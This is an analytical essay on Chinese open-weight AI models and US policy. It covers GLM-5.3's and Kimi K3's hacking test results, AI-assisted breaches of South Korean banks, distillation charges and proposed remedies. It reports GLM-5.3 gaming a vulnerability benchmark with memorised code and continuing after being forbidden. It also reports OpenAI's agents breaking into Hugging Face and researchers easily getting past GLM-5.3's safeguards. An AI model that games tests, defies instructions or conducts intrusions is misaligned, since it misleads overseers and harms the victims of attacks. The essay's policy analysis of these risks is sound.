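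Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, caused more alarm, first at Z.ai itself. In August 2026 the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic published its tests in September in the post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The AI security firm Irregular followed with tests in October, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) compares them with American results. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the counts behind Anthropic's percentages.

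| Model and tester | Test | Result | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI | Running any code the attacker chooses through a V8 flaw | 0 of 41 flaws | 20 of 41 on average for the most capable models |
| Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI | 32-step network attack | Step 17 on average; 1 of 10 attempts completed | Step 28.5 on average; the best models completed 6 and 7 of 10 |
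| GLM-5.3, Anthropic (Blanco) | Building working exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview |
| GLM-5.3, Irregular (AsiaOne) | Multi-stage attack scenarios | 3 of 13 completed at least once | 9 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra, in a test that was not identical |

Kimi K3's one complete attack on a simulated network shows that it can break through a small, badly defended network without human help once someone gives it a way in. Real networks are often harder to attack. The simulated one had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through it that its designers had built in.

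Anthropic's result is the most striking because GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability. The difference of six successes in 410 attempts is too small to show that Mythos Preview is better. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to models with safeguards, so it benefits if customers see unguarded models as dangerous. But CAISI, which has no product to sell, also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks so far, and Irregular said the same of its own tests. However, Irregular's comparison with GPT-6 Astra shows that a model that nearly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits can still be far behind the newest American models at carrying out whole attacks.

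Some benchmark scores may overstate what GLM-5.3 can do with unfamiliar software. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. Irregular has seen the same problem in closed models. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 kept reproducing memorised code after the researchers had explicitly forbidden it, which should worry anyone planning to use it as an agent.

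The models' safeguards did little to stop any of this. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. A single refusal score can mislead. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even under public jailbreaks, but it never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks that lacked an openly malicious purpose.

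### The six-month lag

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP wrote in November 2026 that Chinese models no longer "remain safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. They relied partly on Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview, which they attributed to "an American frontier AI developer".

Government tests broadly support them. In July 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap depends on the task. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and nearly seven months behind on long attacks across a network. AISI treats the second figure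 as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. CAISI later put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, similar to the average lag that Epoch AI, a research group, finds for AI capability in general.

AISI had cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's large jump. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit building, and placed Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. On Anthropic's exploit test, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview within five months. This was faster than a steady six-month lag would allow, though the test covers only one kind of task.

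The chairmen are right that defenders can't count on six months. But Chinese models haven't necessarily caught up, and Kimi K3's results show that a prominent Chinese release can still be well behind. The lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Four months is not long for a hospital or a water company that updates its software slowly.

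### The South Korean bank breaches

The chairmen called South Korea "an early warning". In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of the country's banks and other financial institutions. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that the breaches affected at least 68,000 people and seven institutions. According to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin 119 and Hana 89. The stolen data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

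South Korean officials said early on that they believed the attacker had used ARTEX, an open-source Chinese tool that uses AI to probe computer systems for weaknesses. On 7 October CrowdStrike reported that the attacker had mainly run ARTEX with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. A résumé drafted in one session pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong, but the details were inconsistent, and police had not established whether an individual or a group was responsible.

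Officials' statements about ARTEX therefore support part of the chairmen's account, while the link to DeepSeek's model is based on CrowdStrike's analysis. The case is good evidence that criminals use Chinese models in serious attacks, but weaker evidence that the attack depended on the model's open release. Neither Lee nor The Korea Times reports whether the attacker ran V4.1-Flash privately or through a hosted service, where the host could have monitored for abuse and cut off access. The attacker also used American products.

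The choice of V4.1-Flash suggests that price may matter as much to criminals as peak ability. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. At about a dollar per attempt, an attacker can afford to fail many times. The software around the model also matters, because a tool like ARTEX lets a model that only produces text act on a network.

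The breaches also weakened an argument against restricting open models. Blanco reported that on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly tied the model to a serious attack. CrowdStrike linked it to the breaches the next day. Lambert's point still partly holds, because GLM-5.3 played only a supporting role.

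### Open models in defence

Defenders use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. Selected organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. With an open-weight model, a bank, for example, can examine its own systems without sending details of their flaws to an outside company, and no provider can withdraw the model halfway through the work.

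Safeguards on American models sometimes block defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models, but the models refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Closed developers could reduce this problem by giving verified defenders fuller access, as some already do.

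Some analysts conclude that governments should focus on defence. A column in Lawfare called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to tighten the security of public and private systems. That is sound advice for models already released, because no law can recall the copies of GLM-5.3, but governments still have to decide what to do about the next release. Attackers need only one unpatched flaw, while defenders have to find and fix flaws across all their systems, so even a few months' delay before a more capable model becomes public could prevent some break-ins.

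## Widespread use, dependence and copying from American models

The low prices that may have drawn the South Korean attacker to DeepSeek also attract American companies. Officials warn that these companies will become dependent on Chinese AI, often without distinguishing between adoption, dependence and influence. Adoption is how many people and companies use the models, dependence is how hard it would be for them to stop, and influence is what a developer or the Chinese government could do with adoption or dependence. Censored answers and hidden backdoors can affect anyone who runs the model, even users who could easily switch, but raising prices or withholding new versions works only against users who can't.

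### How widely companies use the models

On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP published a joint report called *Beijing's AI Playbook*. They put Chinese models at 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives Chinese models a much lower share of 17.1% on the repository Hugging Face for November 2025, compared with 15.8% for American models. The two sources' figures cover different periods and may count different things, so the difference between them does not measure growth.

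Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. A company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while an automated testing system may download the same file thousands of times. Someone who uses DeepSeek's model through Amazon downloads nothing. Spending figures also miss much of the use, because the weights are usually free. Longterm Wiki estimates that closed models still account for 80% of the text that AI models process and 95% of revenue, so a large share of downloads doesn't mean a large share of AI use.

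The committees' three case studies are more informative. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

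Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, many Cursor customers were using a Chinese model without knowing it, and download counts would not have included them. The chairmen picked these companies as illustrations, so the cases can't show how common such use is.

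### Price and performance

CAISI's tests suggest that DeepSeek's price advantage is recent and modest. In September 2025 NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, for similar performance. By May 2026 the newer V4 Pro was cheaper than its American comparator, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, according to CAISI (2026). Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

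CAISI compared V4 Pro only with GPT-5.4 mini because it excluded American models that performed much worse or cost much more per token, the unit of text that developers bill for. It used the developers' list prices, but Airbnb pays for American servers instead, so its costs could be quite different. Companies are also attracted to open weights partly because they can download the models, retrain them on their own data and run them on their own machines, which they can't do with GPT-5.4 mini.

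American companies that choose DeepSeek's V4 Pro give up some ability. CAISI found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched models only two months old. CAISI's result is more credible because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the scores and included some that are not public. It found a shorter lag of about six months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026 and roughly matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

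CAISI also combines benchmark results into one score per model. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260, and V4 Pro scored 800. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, they explained that every 400 points on this type of scale multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). In its V4 evaluation, CAISI wrote that the odds triple every 200 points, which gives about 12.5 times.

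GPT-5.5's fourteenfold advantage in odds makes little difference on easy tasks. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. On a hard task that V4 Pro solves 5% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 43% of the time. But on an easy task that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5's success rate should be just above 99%. Summarising a customer's phone call is probably closer to the easy task, so an eight-month lag may hardly matter for much of what Airbnb does.

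### The Huawei comparison

In the foreword to the joint report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen expect AI to follow the same course: low prices attract companies, the models spread into other products, and by the time the terms get worse, leaving is slow and expensive.

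The chairmen have some evidence that Beijing wants this. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described a strategy of cheap exports that make users dependent on Chinese technology. The chairmen also write that leading Chinese developers are operating at heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing.

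But Chinese developers have other reasons to publish weights. Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that open release helps China make up for a shortage of computing power and gives its chipmakers a model to optimise for. Moonshot's experience fits the first reason. Scientific American reported that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Publishing the weights lets other companies meet some of that demand with their own computers.

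The comparison with Huawei is weakest on how hard the technology is to replace. Replacing Huawei base stations requires crews to install new hardware at towers across the country, while replacing a model requires loading a different file, then adjusting and retesting the software around it. DoorDash estimated that this could take up to six months for one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could move most other uses almost immediately. DoorDash is under investigation and has a reason to play down its dependence, and a water utility with few engineers might need longer.

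The chairmen make a stronger argument when they say that models are harder to trace than equipment. An inspector can find a radio on a tower, but a model is harder to recognize once a developer has retrained it, renamed it and sold it inside another product, as Anysphere did. If the government needed to remove a particular model quickly, finding every copy could take longer than replacing them.

### What Beijing could withhold

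The argument also requires that Chinese developers or the government could later worsen the terms, which they have begun to consider. According to CNAS (2026), China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in 2026 to discuss curbing overseas access to their most advanced models, and the options went as far as barring public release. CNAS later described draft Chinese export controls as a possible shift away from open release in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which developers freely release basic models, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

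Developers may also close their models for commercial reasons. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that some Chinese laboratories have started to keep their newest weights private, and cites a view that they can't afford to train expensive models and then give them away. Observers have been predicting a crackdown since January 2025, but Graham Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that open releases have continued.

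Licence terms also vary. The chairmen note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot attached a custom licence to Kimi K3. However, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software. Some American models carry similar restrictions to the Chinese ones. Meta's licence for its Llama models has long required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

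None of these changes would disable a copy of a model that a company already has. If Alibaba closed its next Qwen model, Airbnb could keep running the current one while it looked for a replacement. It would lose upgrades and possibly a low price, but the harm would be gradual. A company that uses DeepSeek's own hosted service is much more exposed, because DeepSeek could cut it off overnight.

Losing access would hurt more if no good alternatives remained. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said that China was using state policy and capital to kill competition. If free Chinese models discourage American companies from publishing their own, a later cut-off would leave users with ageing weights or closed models. The best American open-weight model placed tenth in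 the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. The possible loss of alternatives is a better reason for concern than the Huawei comparison, because it depends on the state of the whole market rather than on how quickly one company can switch.

### The distillation charge

American officials and companies also say that Chinese developers made their progress partly by copying American models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, records its answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Developers routinely and legitimately do this with their own models, but American companies object when competitors do it with theirs, because their terms of use forbid it.

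In January 2025 OpenAI said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and the Select Committee repeated the accusation that April. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, with only about 150,000 of them from DeepSeek. The White House made a broader accusation in April 2026, a week before the two committees opened their investigation, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*.

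The most detailed government accusation came on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and FBI. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them, hid behind proxy services known as "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically when an American company blocked one. The agencies concluded that such distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy.

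Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but at least eight of the 12 models came out after R1. They include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, both too late for DeepSeek to have distilled them by mid-2025.

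The most likely explanation is that the agencies used "R1 and V3" loosely to include later versions. NIST treats R1-0528 and V3.1 as separate models, and DeepSeek could have used newer American models to train these and their successors. This would explain the names but not the dates. The errors weaken the case about the original R1, whose release caused the alarm, though they don't show that DeepSeek is innocent. The models on the list that clearly predate R1, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were not reasoning models like R1.

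Moonshot's list includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence allows almost any use, so training on its outputs would not normally be an offence. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, about five weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3, which left enough time for the data to influence the last stages of training but not to build the model from scratch.

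DeepSeek's researchers denied the central charge about R1, that it had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, in their replies to reviewers of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. They said, however, that its base model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. Chinese commentators have mostly challenged American motives. In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), the state newspaper Global Times quoted experts who called the DoorDash inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

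CSIS believes that DeepSeek also made real advances, and the technical record supports this. Distillation can teach a model what to answer, but it doesn't make the model cheap to run. DeepSeek lowered running costs partly with a design that activates only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters for each token, and a method that reduces the memory needed for long texts. It published both, and other researchers have since reproduced the basic training method behind R1 on small models. The agencies are right that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading, but DeepSeek had already stated in its paper that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

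It is also unclear how much of this copying is illegal. Using false accounts may be fraud, and breaking terms of use is a breach of contract. It is harder to argue that the outputs are stolen property, because the US Copyright Office doesn't consider purely machine-generated text copyrightable. The American developers themselves face lawsuits from writers and publishers over training data.

### Proposed remedies

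The chairmen made 12 recommendations, which combine restrictions on Chinese models with support for American ones. Other proposals overlap with theirs.

| Remedy | Advocates | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity Listing of developers | Supporters of tighter export controls | Z.ai (Zhipu) listed since January 2025 |
| Bar on federal systems and contract work | The two chairmen | In force for DeepSeek, through the defence law and the DHS order; a proposal for other Chinese developers |
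| Disclosure of a model's origin | The two chairmen | A proposal |
| Rapid assessments and security standards | CNAS | CAISI tests some major releases |
| Support for American open models | The two chairmen and other House Republicans | A bill was advancing in Congress in September |

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Listing a developer can make it harder for it to buy American chips, but does not stop Americans from downloading its weights. Z.ai released both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 while on the list. The committees found that a Chinese military tender in July required the use of DeepSeek. That may justify denying chips to DeepSeek, but it is little evidence of a risk to Airbnb, because any army can download open weights. For example, researchers linked to the Chinese military have built a tool on Meta's Llama.

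The chairmen's proposed ban on Chinese models in federal contract work would go further than the existing rules on DeepSeek. The chairmen would also keep the models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and allow only narrow waivers. But a contractor can't comply if it doesn't know what its software contains. Before Composer 2's origin became public, a defence supplier using Cursor could have broken such a rule with no way of knowing.

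Disclosure therefore has to come first. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models behind a product, and a standard for recording where models come from. Disclosure would cost honest companies little and would help buyers who want to test for censorship or insecure code, whichever country the model came from. It would not reliably catch a company that lies, especially one that has heavily retrained the model.

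CNAS puts more weight on testing. It wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release, and to set security testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. CAISI would have to work much faster to meet that deadline, since it took seven days to publish preliminary results on Kimi K3 and 22 days to publish a fuller assessment of GLM-5.2. A three-day assessment could warn users about weak safeguards, but it probably could not include a serious search for backdoors. The practices for cloud hosts may be more useful, because many companies rent access to a model and never inspect its weights.

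Companies choose Chinese open models largely for their price and flexibility, so support for American open models would do most to reduce dependence on Chinese ones. Two senior House Republicans have urged President Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill in Congress would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Training would still need funding, and American developers, like Chinese ones, have difficulty recovering the cost of a model they give away.

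This remedy also conflicts with the concern about misuse. An American open model good enough to replace GLM-5.3 would probably be about as useful to attackers, who could strip its safeguards just as easily. The chairmen warn that China is making powerful hacking tools freely available, yet they want the United States to publish models that can compete with China's. Congress could ease the conflict by supporting open models that are good at ordinary business tasks, such as summarising and customer service, and leaving the strongest hacking abilities to closed models. DoorDash and Airbnb would lose little, but a programming company like Anysphere might lose more, because the skills that help a model write software also help it find and exploit flaws.
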